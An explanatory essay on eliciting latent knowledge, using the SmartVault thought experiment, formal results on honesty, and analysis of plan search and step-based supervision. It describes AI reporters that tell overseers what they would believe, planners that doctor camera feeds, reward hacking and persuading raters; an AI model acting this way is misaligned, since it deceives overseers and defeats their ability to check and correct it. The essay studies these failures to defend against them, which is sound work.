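# Why it is hard to check whether a superhuman AI model is telling the truth

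## What does it mean to check whether a model is telling the truth?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has worked out about the world when the people asking cannot check for themselves. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by having an overseer (a person, a team or another AI system) score its outputs, then training the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This works well enough for questions the overseer can answer. For other questions, the score reflects only how the output looked to the overseer, and there will be many such questions in any domain where the model is more capable than people.

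### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (devices that can act on the room, such as locks and motors). The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

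The AI has a predictor, which takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People say whether they like some of these forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their verdicts. A planner then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video that model scores highly. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, and the best defence against a clever robbery may well be something no person could follow.

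The verdicts are based only on the videos. Suppose one action sequence keeps the diamond on its pedestal, and another loses the diamond but leaves a convincing fake or a doctored camera feed. The two videos match and get the same score, so the search does not favour the sequence that protects the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues think adding independent sensors, such as extra cameras, is a good idea, but they don't rely on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around all the sensors at once, and an owner who keeps buying more to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an arms race he would do better to avoid. Sending a person in to look has the same weakness as adding another sensor, because in the worst case the plan incapacitates the visitor and forges the visitor's report.

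Christiano and colleagues propose asking the AI instead. To predict correctly what a doctored camera will show, the predictor must somehow have taken the doctoring into account. A neural network does this in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between its input and its output. They propose attaching a reporter, an extra part of the model that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, he can reject the plan without needing to learn how the theft would have worked.

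Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not divide neatly into these components. The names still help distinguish between forecasting, choosing actions and answering questions. A model could answer questions badly even if it forecasts and chooses actions extremely well.

### Truthfulness and honesty

People use "telling the truth" to mean either being truthful or being honest. An answer is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states what the speaker's own understanding of the world makes most probable. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) explains that one would verify truthfulness by comparing the statement with the world, and honesty by comparing it with the belief behind it.

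Honest answers can be false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who must rely on linesmen to judge offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but this time they are wrong, and the referee makes an honest mistake by repeating their call. Another referee has perfect linesmen but is convinced that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest, but his mistake comes from a false belief about his linesmen, whereas the first referee lacked information.

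Dishonest answers can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. Guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, says he is in the cemetery, where the man happens to be. A guard who checked Ibbieta's answer by going there would have judged him a reliable informant.

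Friedl and colleagues turn honesty into a formula. Let *Y* be the thing asked about, let *o* be everything the agent observes when it answers, and let P_A be the probabilities that the agent's own model assigns. The answer "*Y* = *y*" is honest exactly when

P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

An answer is honest under this definition if the agent, given what it observes, considers no other value more probable. This "best guess" standard is fairly lenient. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, is honest when it flatly states that the sun is shining. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one could read the question as a request for the probabilities, and they choose the best guess partly because current language models mostly make plain assertions. The choice matters for a vault, because an agent that puts the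 chance of the diamond being safe at 51% can honestly answer yes, while most owners would want to know the probability.

Honesty is still a good target because any agent that has probabilities can report its best guess, even when it lacks the evidence to be truthful. For a very capable model, honesty and truthfulness also largely coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of simple decision settings, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations are enough to settle the answer and its capability passes some threshold. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch, where a model's concepts do not match human ones.

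Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard for AI systems, because it doesn't require anyone to decide what it means for a machine to believe something. It also closes a loophole they call "strategic delusion." Under an honesty rule, a system that is rewarded for saying something false has an incentive to come to believe it. Their preference seems right where a court or an auditor can establish the facts. In the SmartVault, nobody outside the model can establish them, so the owner can't grade the model's answers for truth.

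Grading for honesty is hard for a different reason, because it requires some access to what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as writing a press statement, and count a contradiction as a lie. Among the models of early 2025 that they tested, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The scores are out of date, but they are decent evidence that accuracy and honesty are different properties.

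If a model gives the same false answer under neutral questioning as it does under pressure, MASK records a false belief and scores the model as inaccurate but honest, even if it is lying. A reporter that says the diamond is safe however the owner phrases the question would get the same score. Ren and colleagues can at least notice the inaccuracy, because they chose propositions whose truth or falsity they already knew. Without that knowledge or some other way to examine the model, they could not test whether it was honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty in such cases as "operationally undefined".

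### Facts the overseer cannot see

The presence of the diamond is a latent variable for the vault's owner, meaning a fact about the world that he cannot observe directly. Whether a fact is latent depends on the observer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. In ELK, a fact is latent if whoever asks the questions cannot observe it directly, whether or not the model can.

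Feedback in training can depend only on what the overseer observes. A developer can therefore reward the model when the overseer concludes that the diamond is there, but cannot make the reward depend on whether it is really there.

A model can know more than its overseer about a latent variable because it has more information, as Galle did with his telescope, or because it infers more from the same information. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second case with a drone that has a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A human operator receives both feeds directly and sees the same data as the drone's AI. The operator can't interpret the LiDAR points, but the AI can use them to determine the size and distance of nearby objects.

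If the model merely has more information, the developers can in principle solve the problem by sharing the data. This wouldn't help the drone's operator, who already has all the data. The SmartVault is mostly like the drone case. The owner can have the full video and the full list of actions, but he doesn't understand what those actions do.

### When a model "knows" that its answer is wrong

Calling an answer dishonest presupposes that the model had something better to say. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one before somebody solves the problem. They work with informal tests instead. To convict a reporter, one has to argue that:

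- the model understands the question, for instance because it can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical variants of it;
- the answer is unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete and that the situation is a clear example and not a borderline one;
- the model knows that the answer is wrong, most plausibly because it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

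Suppose a plan swaps the diamond for a replica. The predictor forecasts a video of a diamond because its calculation includes the replica. It can also predict how people use phrases like "still in the room". If the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room, the answer is false and misreports information that the predictor has.

The same work gives a longer checklist that covers the model's internals. Some feature of the model's computation should track the fact reliably, and that tracking should improve the model's predictions. A number inside the network that correlates with the diamond's location but is never used by the predictor would not qualify. Christiano and colleagues offer these criteria as strong evidence of knowledge, not as necessary conditions, and leave the final decision to human judgement. Philosophers have stricter standards for calling something a belief, but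 the looser tests are defensible as long as the failures under discussion are blatant, such as replacing a diamond with glass.

Christiano and colleagues keep to questions with plain factual answers, an approach they call "narrow" elicitation. It covers whether a diamond is in a room, but not whether it is still the same diamond after someone has replaced its atoms one by one over many years. Narrow elicitation also doesn't require a model to teach people new concepts. If its overseers think that miasma causes flu and the model has worked out that viruses do, it doesn't have to explain virology.

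The restriction to clear-cut questions is partly methodological, since a proposed solution that fails on them can be rejected without arguing about harder ones. But Christiano and colleagues also suspect that narrow answers might be enough for safety. If people can reliably find out whether they are alive, fed and unharmed, they can leave the difficult questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. And something has already gone wrong if it is debatable whether the people in a forecast are alive and healthy.

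But narrow elicitation would miss some kinds of manipulation, a problem they discuss at length. If an advertisement were designed to change someone's values over five years, every plain question about that person's welfare would still have a reassuring and true answer. Their ideas for catching such manipulation by other means are tentative.

### Answers, plans and internal states

The owner of the vault can look for a problem in three places. One is the plan itself. If he can trace each action to its effects, he doesn't need to trust the reporter. But the planner is valuable largely because it finds sequences of actions that he couldn't have found, and he often can't trace those. If he accepted only plans he could follow, the vault would be safer to own but would stop fewer thieves.

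He can try to check the internal state behind the plan by examining the network's activations. In the easiest case, a single neuron, one unit of the network, represents whether the diamond is there, and he can read its activation. Even then, Christiano and colleagues warn, the neuron might instead represent "a human thinks there is a diamond", and he would have to study its connections to other neurons to tell. In harder cases, the human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, and an investigator who searches long enough can think he has found a structure that is not there. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the short notice that announced the 2021 work, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

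The overseer can still check the model's answers, which are simple to collect and, wherever the overseer knows the facts, easy to score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the worry that a model may have internal features that track the truth while training fits its outputs to what the evaluator can observe. If one reporter says what happened and another says what an overseer would believe after watching the video, their answers match whenever the overseer would be right.

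## Why is training on answers that people can check not enough?

The obvious way to train a reporter, which Christiano and colleagues treat as their baseline, is to start with questions that people can answer. The developers let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. Sometimes it interferes with the camera, but so clumsily that everybody notices. People watch the videos and answer questions about them, and the developers adjust the reporter until its answers match the people's answers. Then the developers ask the reporter about a much stronger AI's plans, which nobody can follow, and hope that it still answers honestly.

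Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first, since the most natural way to answer questions may be to put the predictor's existing understanding into words. They still reject the baseline because they can describe another reporter that would do just as well in training and fail afterwards.

### Two reporters with the same score

Their test case assumes that the predictor and the people who label the videos both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The variables that point to a given variable are its parents, and the net specifies how probable each value of a variable is for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

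P(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = P(*v*₁ | parents of *v*₁) × … × P(*v*ₙ | parents of *v*ₙ).

Anyone who has such a net and learns the values of some variables can calculate probabilities for the rest. This calculation is called inference.

The predictor's net might include variables as broad as whether the diamond is in the room and as narrow as the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the values of its two inputs, the first part of the video and the proposed actions, and infers the values of all the other variables. These include the second part of the video, which is its forecast.

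A person labelling the data has a different net. She sees both parts of the video and the list of actions, infers the other variables in her net, and answers each question using the relevant variables.

Suppose a plan slides a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and drops the diamond through a hatch, using steps that the person watching the video can't follow. Before she sees the second part of the video, she gives the diamond a 90% chance of being safe. She assumes that the camera would certainly show a diamond if the diamond were safe, and would have only a 1% chance of showing one if it were gone. The video shows a diamond, so her probability that it is safe rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 99.9%. The predictor's net, which has variables for the photograph and the hatch, gives the diamond a 2% chance of being safe.

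Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could be attached to this predictor:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's probabilities into the person's terms. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which of the person's values it falls under. Here it answers that the diamond is gone.
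- The **human simulator** takes only the two parts of the video and the actions from the predictor, and repeats the person's inference on them. It arrives at 99.9% and answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano had already written down a formula for an idealised version of the human's answer in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Let *q* be a question, *ω* the person's observations, *s* a possible state of the world and O(*s*) what the person would observe in that state. Then

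HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*)).

The person works out which states fit her observations and uses the resulting probabilities to answer the question. A human simulator does the same computation, with the forecast video as part of *ω*. A direct translator would convert the predictor's own probabilities into her terms and then apply the same Answer function.

During training, the developers measure the reporter with a loss, a number that rises when its answers differ from the labels. In the easy cases, the person's belief about the diamond is correct, so both reporters match her labels and have the same loss. The labels therefore don't favor either reporter during gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss. If gradient descent produces the human simulator, the owner is no better off, since the reporter will approve any plan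 that would have fooled him.

Christiano and colleagues admit that no real network will reason with a single tidy Bayes net. But they reject a training strategy as soon as they find a possible case in which it fails, and they see no reason why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. This is a fair way to test a strategy that is meant to work no matter how a model reasons, but it doesn't tell us how often the baseline would fail in practice.

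One fix is to take labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer who checked only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so training will penalize a reporter that copies viewers. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed person, who checks all hundred, would also match the operator's labels. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

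### Mistakes in the labels

So far, we have assumed that every label is correct. If the developers have 10,000 questions labelled this way, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer all of them correctly, so they get the same score.

Now suppose that 50 labels are predictably wrong because the labellers always mistake a glass replica for the diamond in evening light. The direct translator answers these 50 questions correctly, so it disagrees with the labels and has an error rate of 0.5%. The human simulator makes the same mistake as the labellers and matches all 50 labels, so the loss now favours the dishonest reporter.

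It matters that the mistakes are predictable. If the 50 errors were random slips, the human simulator couldn't predict them either, and both reporters would miss 50. Friedl and colleagues likewise say that an agent may still have an incentive to be honest when its evaluators' mistakes are random, but may gain by exploiting mistakes it can learn to predict.

People disagree about how serious this is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, expected it to be a problem for sufficiently powerful systems, because the best possible predictor of the labels will always model the person who gave them. Christiano and colleagues think that label errors are probably manageable. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, which removes many arbitrary judgements from the data. They also note that a reporter that needs less data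 can tolerate a higher error rate. If 10,000 examples are enough, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless, because the training set would probably contain no errors. The 50 errors in the example above are more than fifty times too many by that standard.

They consider the tie the more important problem, because training could produce the human simulator even if every label were correct. Something other than the labels has to favour the direct translator. If the developers could find something that does, it would also make up for some labelling errors. In the example, it would have to outweigh 50 wrong answers.

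### The same problem as a theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalize this argument with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with two additional kinds of variable. A decision variable stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility variable stands for the reward.

An agent that judges whether code is correct illustrates the problem of generalising from easy questions to hard ones. Its evaluator is a human engineer, and it gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. On simple snippets, the engineer can tell whether the code works, so the verdict is correct. Adversarial snippets contain bugs too subtle for the engineer, who can't tell whether the code is correct and can only give a best guess. An agent that always gives the engineer's best guess is an evaluation simulator. Christiano's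 human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

A change in conditions, such as the move from simple snippets to adversarial ones, alters some probabilities in the diagram. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it responds to every such change with an optimal policy, a rule for answering that earns the highest expected reward. In their example, a weather reporter's reward depends on the actual weather. When its wind gauge jams and keeps showing "no wind", a robustly capable reporter stops relying on the gauge and works out the wind from its other measurements.

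Theorem 4.1 is the result that honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and observe enough to settle the question. The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Jon Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the paper. An agent's regret *δ* is the expected reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. Richens and Everitt showed that if the regret is small under every change in conditions, the agent's probabilities must be close to the real ones, with an error of at most some constant *c* times *δ*. The weather reporter example shows why, since an agent that always copes with a broken gauge must have learned how the gauge is related to the wind.

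If the agent's observations settle the question, the real probability of the true answer given those observations is 1, so the agent gives that answer a probability of at least 1 − *cδ*. If *cδ* is below one half, the agent considers the true answer more probable than all the others combined. Its best guess is then true, so its honest answer is also truthful.

The theorem holds for almost all diagrams that meet two requirements. The best policy must depend on the conditions, and the agent's decision must influence nothing except its reward. A reporter whose answer determines whether the vault carries out a plan arguably violates the second requirement. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension of the theorem to such cases.

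Rewarding the truth would therefore be a good way to train for honesty, if anyone could do it. It would work even when the agent doesn't know the truth. Suppose the football referee with fallible linesmen earns one point for each call that an infallible video review confirms. The reward he expects for calling *y* is P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*), the probability he gives to *y*. His best policy is to make the call he thinks most probable, which is how Friedl and colleagues define honesty.

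Economists have known for decades how to reward honest reports. A proper scoring rule pays a weather forecaster so that she does best by stating her real probabilities. But using the rule requires knowing what the weather turned out to be, and the SmartVault's owner never finds out what happened to the diamond. Friedl and colleagues add that scoring rules and auctions reward honest reporting in the situation where someone makes the report. In ELK, the developers want training to produce an agent that stays honest later, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

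**Lemma 1.** Suppose two reward functions have the same optimal policies under all the training conditions, but very different optimal behaviour under some other condition. If the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, it might produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

The proof describes one such agent, which always does what is best for the unintended reward function. In training, this is also best for the intended one, so the method might produce this agent. Under the new condition, the agent is still competent but does very badly by the intended standard. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can occur in any kind of task.

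By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given the agent's observations, the answer most likely to be true differs from the evaluator's most likely verdict.

Suppose the engineer usually overlooks a certain kind of bug. Given the evidence about one snippet, the code is 95% likely to be faulty, and the engineer is 90% likely to approve it. The answer "correct" then has an expected reward of 0.9, against 0.1 for "incorrect", so an optimal agent answers "correct". By the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, a capable agent also has an accurate view of the code, so it gives an answer that it considers false. This is the same problem as the 50 predictable errors, except that the honest reporter is no longer optimal, so it is no longer one of the reporters that training might find.

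Theorem 5.2 covers perfect feedback, where the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, such as on adversarial code. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a reward for giving the best guess about *Y* with a reward for matching *E*. As long as the engineer is always right, the same answers are optimal for both. On adversarial code, the optimal answers differ, so Lemma 1 applies. Checking every label with extreme care would not help, because the proof already assumes that every label is correct. An evaluator who is never wrong under any conditions the agent might meet would help, but there would then be little need to elicit anything.

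### How much the theorems prove

The word "may" in Theorem 5.2 depends on how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". They call a training method indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either. In their example, a method that keeps training the agent until it passes a capability threshold isn't indifferent, because it never produces a new agent below that threshold.

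In real training, gradient descent finds some of the networks that fit the data far more easily than others, even when the designers haven't chosen which to favour. This tendency, called inductive bias, depends on the architecture and on what the network has already learned. If it reliably favoured the direct translator, the baseline would work and the theorem wouldn't apply.

According to the paper's more strongly worded abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This is right about what feedback alone can guarantee, but it doesn't mean that such training will fail. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training produces an evaluation simulator, and it is compatible with a method that produces honest agents 99 times out of 100. But developers can't claim to have such a method if they don't know whether theirs tends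 to produce honest agents or evaluation simulators, and they can't learn this from good scores on checkable questions.

The theorem shows that a bad rule can fit the data, but that alone is no reason for alarm, because any finite set of examples fits countless rules that disagree elsewhere. Some rules that fit a million photographs of dogs would label the next dog a teapot, yet image classifiers work reasonably well on new photographs. Those rules are contrived, and there is no particular reason for training to find them. "Say what the evaluator would believe" is a much more serious competitor to telling the truth, because it is a short description of a coherent policy and describes exactly how the labels were produced.

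Theorem 5.1 has an unhedged conclusion, but it applies only to agents that are exactly optimal. An honest agent that lost half a percent of its reward to labelling errors wouldn't count as robustly capable in training, although most developers would be satisfied with its score. Training that stops short of the optimum could therefore leave an agent honest. Even so, the theorem implies that more thorough training gives an agent less room to be honest where its evaluators are predictably wrong.

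The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. In the code example, both have the concept of correct code and the agent can name what it knows, but the evaluation simulator is still possible. A model that thought entirely in human concepts could therefore still learn to tell its evaluators what they would believe, so the basic difficulty does not depend on the model having an unfamiliar internal format. Such a format might still affect which reporter is easier to learn, and therefore whether penalties on complexity or computation could make training favor the honest one.

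### The case for optimism

Christiano describes the hopeful view in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it has inferred that executives are holding merger talks, the owner wants to hear about both the talks and the merger it expects. The developers train it only on questions that people can answer reliably.

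Some researchers hope that there is a simple way to translate the AI's model of the world into ordinary language, which would make answering honestly a natural thing for the AI to learn. After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those who were optimistic about alignment expected some strategy like this to work once models were smart enough.

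It is more reasonable to hope that honest translation will generalize from easy cases to hard ones than to hope the same of other skills, because an honest translator does the same thing in every case. In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano contrasts this with making good decisions, which don't follow any single pattern. In the vault example, the rule that turns a position into "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack" is the same whether the thief was clumsy or brilliant. A reporter that has learned the rule on easy cases has nothing new to learn for the hard ones, provided that the predictor represents both in the same way.

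The human simulator is just as uniform as the honest reporter, though, since it makes the same kind of inference on every video. Uniformity is a reason to expect that whichever reporter training finds will keep answering in the same way. To expect training to find the honest one, optimists also need translation to be easier to learn than simulation.

Christiano argues that training on answers people can check may not be enough. An AI that already has to predict people can reuse that ability to predict their answers, but it might have to learn from scratch how to translate its own thoughts into words. His first step in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* (2021) was to change the learning process so that it would not be strongly biased towards predicting human answers. Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people have written, so this concern applies to them directly.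 But the same text has also taught them a great deal about how to describe the world, which might make translation easy to learn too. The argument about reuse therefore doesn't settle whether translating is harder to learn than predicting human answers.

Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* proposes an experiment on a model that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen few translations. Developers would train it to answer English questions about French sentences, rewarding accurate answers about grammar and word meanings, but not about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers could then check whether it reports what it has learned about tone.

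Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail. He was more hopeful about also rewarding answers about tone for being plausible and consistent, without checking whether they were true. For example, if the model is asked whether the author is sad and replies that "en colère" means "angry", even someone who knows no French can mark it down for not answering the question. As the checks get stricter, the model has to either tell the truth or become very good at making things up. Since it already has to tell the truth about grammar and vocabulary, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest thing to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at roughly 50%.

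A critic in the discussion put the chance of a negative result at over 80%. The critic argued that rewarding plausibility tends to produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. A model could fall anywhere between complete honesty and complete fabrication, giving coherent but often inaccurate answers, and still pass every check in training. Christiano replied that coherence is hard to fake, because a model has to understand what the terms mean to people before its answers will be consistent under every line of questioning. This seems right for a handful of related questions about a French sentence. It is less reassuring for a human simulator, which understands the terms and whose answers are consistent because they all come from one person's view of the world.

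The critic also pointed out that someone can doubt that honesty will generalise to questions people can't check and still expect AI assistance to leave very few such questions. Christiano agreed that a negative result would be evidence only against optimism about generalisation.

Christiano had his own doubts about the French experiment. The text that a language model learns from contains many honest answers to questions about French and few convincing fabrications. This may make it easier for the model to learn to answer honestly, an advantage it would not have on subjects no human understands. He suggested repeating the test with a model that plays a game such as StarCraft and has never read anything about the game.

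He also wanted to use only three to five categories of question, although models usually generalise better from thousands. His reason was that the real problem has very few steps: questions that people can answer at once, questions that take careful thought, questions where careful people go wrong but a thorough analysis catches the mistake, and questions that people never get right. Developers can train on the first three and have to hope that the model generalises to the fourth. Any experiment of this kind needs somebody who can mark the held-out answers, as the bilingual speakers do for tone, so even after a clear success, developers would still be extrapolating to the questions that people never get right.

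## What changes when the model plans better than its overseers?

How often a reporter faces questions that people never get right depends on how the plans are chosen. If the SmartVault's owner picked action sequences at random, nearly all of them would do something harmless and pointless, such as turning a fan on and off, so a reporter that failed only on sophisticated forgeries would hardly ever fail. But the planner searches for high-scoring plans, and a long enough search will find a forgery that scores as well as a real success.

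A planner can choose a plan that doctors the footage without any intention to deceive. Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing the planner as a brute-force search, a program that tries every possible action sequence. It returns a plan with doctored footage because the plan scores highly, which is also why it would return a plan that works. A more realistic planner would use learned rules of thumb to decide which sequences to try, and Christiano and colleagues would want to elicit the knowledge in those learned parts as well. Training can also favor behavior that looks good without any explicit search. For example, a model that developers reward for pleasing human raters can learn to persuade them.

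### Searching for plans that look good

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera so well that nobody watching can tell, and one in a million really does keep the diamond safe from a skilled thief. Both kinds get top marks, and all other plans score lower. If the planner searches through *N* plans picked at random, then

P(at least one tampering plan) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

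A search over 100 plans has about a 1% chance of turning up a tampering plan. An owner who tested the vault with such a search would probably see no tampering and might conclude that the design was sound. A search over 100,000 plans will include about ten tampering plans on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The chance that it includes a plan that really works is only about 10%.

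Searching long enough to find both kinds of plan doesn't solve the problem, because they score the same. The share of top-scoring plans that tamper is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001), or about 99%.

Now suppose the owner has a reporter that catches 99% of the tampering plans and never flags a plan that works, and the owner rejects every plan it flags. One plan in a million still tampers and gets past the reporter, and one in a million really works, so half of the accepted plans tamper. In general, if the reporter misses a fraction *m* of the tampering plans, the share of accepted plans that tamper is 100*m* / (100*m* + 1).

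| Tampering that the reporter misses | Accepted plans that tamper |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A human simulator belongs in the top row, since by assumption no human viewer can detect any of this tampering.

Average accuracy, the usual way to grade a reporter, would be badly misleading here. On plans drawn at random, the reporter that catches 99% of tampering is about 99.9999% accurate, but even a reporter that always denies tampering is 99.99% accurate. The owner needs to know how often the reporter is wrong about the plans that the search returns, and the search returns only plans that already look perfect in every other way. Asking the reporter again doesn't help if it makes the same mistake about the same plan each time.

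The example depends heavily on tampering being a hundred times more common than success. If success were a hundred times more common instead, only 1% of top-scoring plans would tamper without a reporter, and about one in 10,000 with it. Nobody knows the real ratio for any serious task, but there is some reason to expect tampering to become more common relative to success as tasks get harder. Fewer plans will stop a very good burglar than an ordinary one, while a doctored camera feed looks the same whoever is breaking in. If so, tampering will be most common, relative to success, in the tasks where an owner would most want a superhuman planner.

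### More sensors, or weaker planners

An extra sensor has much the same effect as a reporter. Suppose the owner puts a scale under the pedestal, and it exposes 99 of every 100 plans that fool the camera. Half of the top-scoring plans then involve tampering. Adding another sensor that is just as good and completely independent lowers that share to about 1%, which many owners would accept.

Real sensors are rarely that independent. All three might send their readings to the same computer. If one plan in ten million takes over that computer, at least about 9% of the top-scoring plans will involve tampering, no matter how many sensors the owner adds. Christiano and colleagues accept that sensors could work, but object that their success would be "at best an empirical contingency", something that happens to be true of today's planners and may not be true of later ones.

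They also consider not building systems that choose plans for their predicted results even when people can't understand the plans, and they agree that this would avoid the risk. But they worry that such systems might be very effective, which would create strong incentives to build them, and that somebody might deploy one despite the danger. They therefore want an honest reporter that adds little to the cost of training, so that nobody gains much by leaving it out.

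This argument is about what other people will do, and it doesn't give a careful developer any reason to use such a planner. Christiano and colleagues attribute a reasonable reply to some people who are optimistic about alignment, which is that developers might get by with weaker AIs trained only on tasks that people can break down into comprehensible pieces. Those AIs could then help people reach a safer position, for instance by working on alignment themselves. The disagreement is largely about how much performance developers would have to give up, and for how long. If comprehensible methods are nearly as good as the alternative, developers lose little by holding back, and competitors may go along with it. If those methods are far worse, restraint probably has to come from rules that everyone follows.

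A milder form of restraint is to keep the planner but let it search less. In the example, cutting the search from 100,000 plans to 100 makes the owner very unlikely to end up with a tampering plan, but it also cuts the chance of finding a working plan to one in 10,000. If the shorter search turns up a top-scoring plan, that plan is still 99% likely to be a forgery, because searching less doesn't change the mix of plans. Limiting search is therefore sensible when a mediocre plan will do, but gives the owner very little when the task needs an exceptional one.

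### Rewarding steps instead of results

A planner can get a high score by tampering only if the score depends on the result. Outcome-based supervision rewards only the result, while process-based supervision rewards the steps a model takes. Most of the early work was on mathematics. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts that Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022, and that Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that feedback on every step of a solution worked better than feedback on the final answer alone.

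Developers now have a practical reason to evaluate a model's intermediate steps as well as its final result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, explains that a single reward at the end of a run gives a sparser and noisier signal about each step as the run gets longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds the safety concern that rewarding only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained and lets agents discover degenerate shortcuts.

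The version that bears most directly on the vault is *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything good that follows from it, so an agent can learn a long series of steps that pays off only at the end. Under MONA, each step has to pay for itself. Its reward is

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is what the step earns immediately and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Training maximises this sum one step at a time and ignores later rewards.

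Suppose an agent can loosen a ceiling panel, which loses it 1 point, and then lower a photograph of the diamond through the gap, which earns it 10 points because the video looks perfect. In ordinary training, the agent learns to loosen the panel because doing so leads to a net gain of 9 points. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no use for a loose panel gives no approval for loosening it, so the step is worth −1 and the agent has no incentive to learn it. The overseer doesn't need to foresee the photograph for this to work.

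If a panel happens to be loose, lowering the photograph still earns 10 points immediately. *MONA* accepts this limitation. It aims to replace tricks that take many steps with tricks that take only one, which it argues are easier to deal with.

The more serious drawback is that good plans can also begin with steps that make no sense to the overseer. If a good plan for protecting the diamond starts with loosening a panel, the overseer won't approve that step either. An agent trained with MONA can still surprise its overseer, since people often recognise a good move they wouldn't have thought of. But it can't learn a strategy whose value nobody sees until it has worked, and such strategies are what made the planner attractive.

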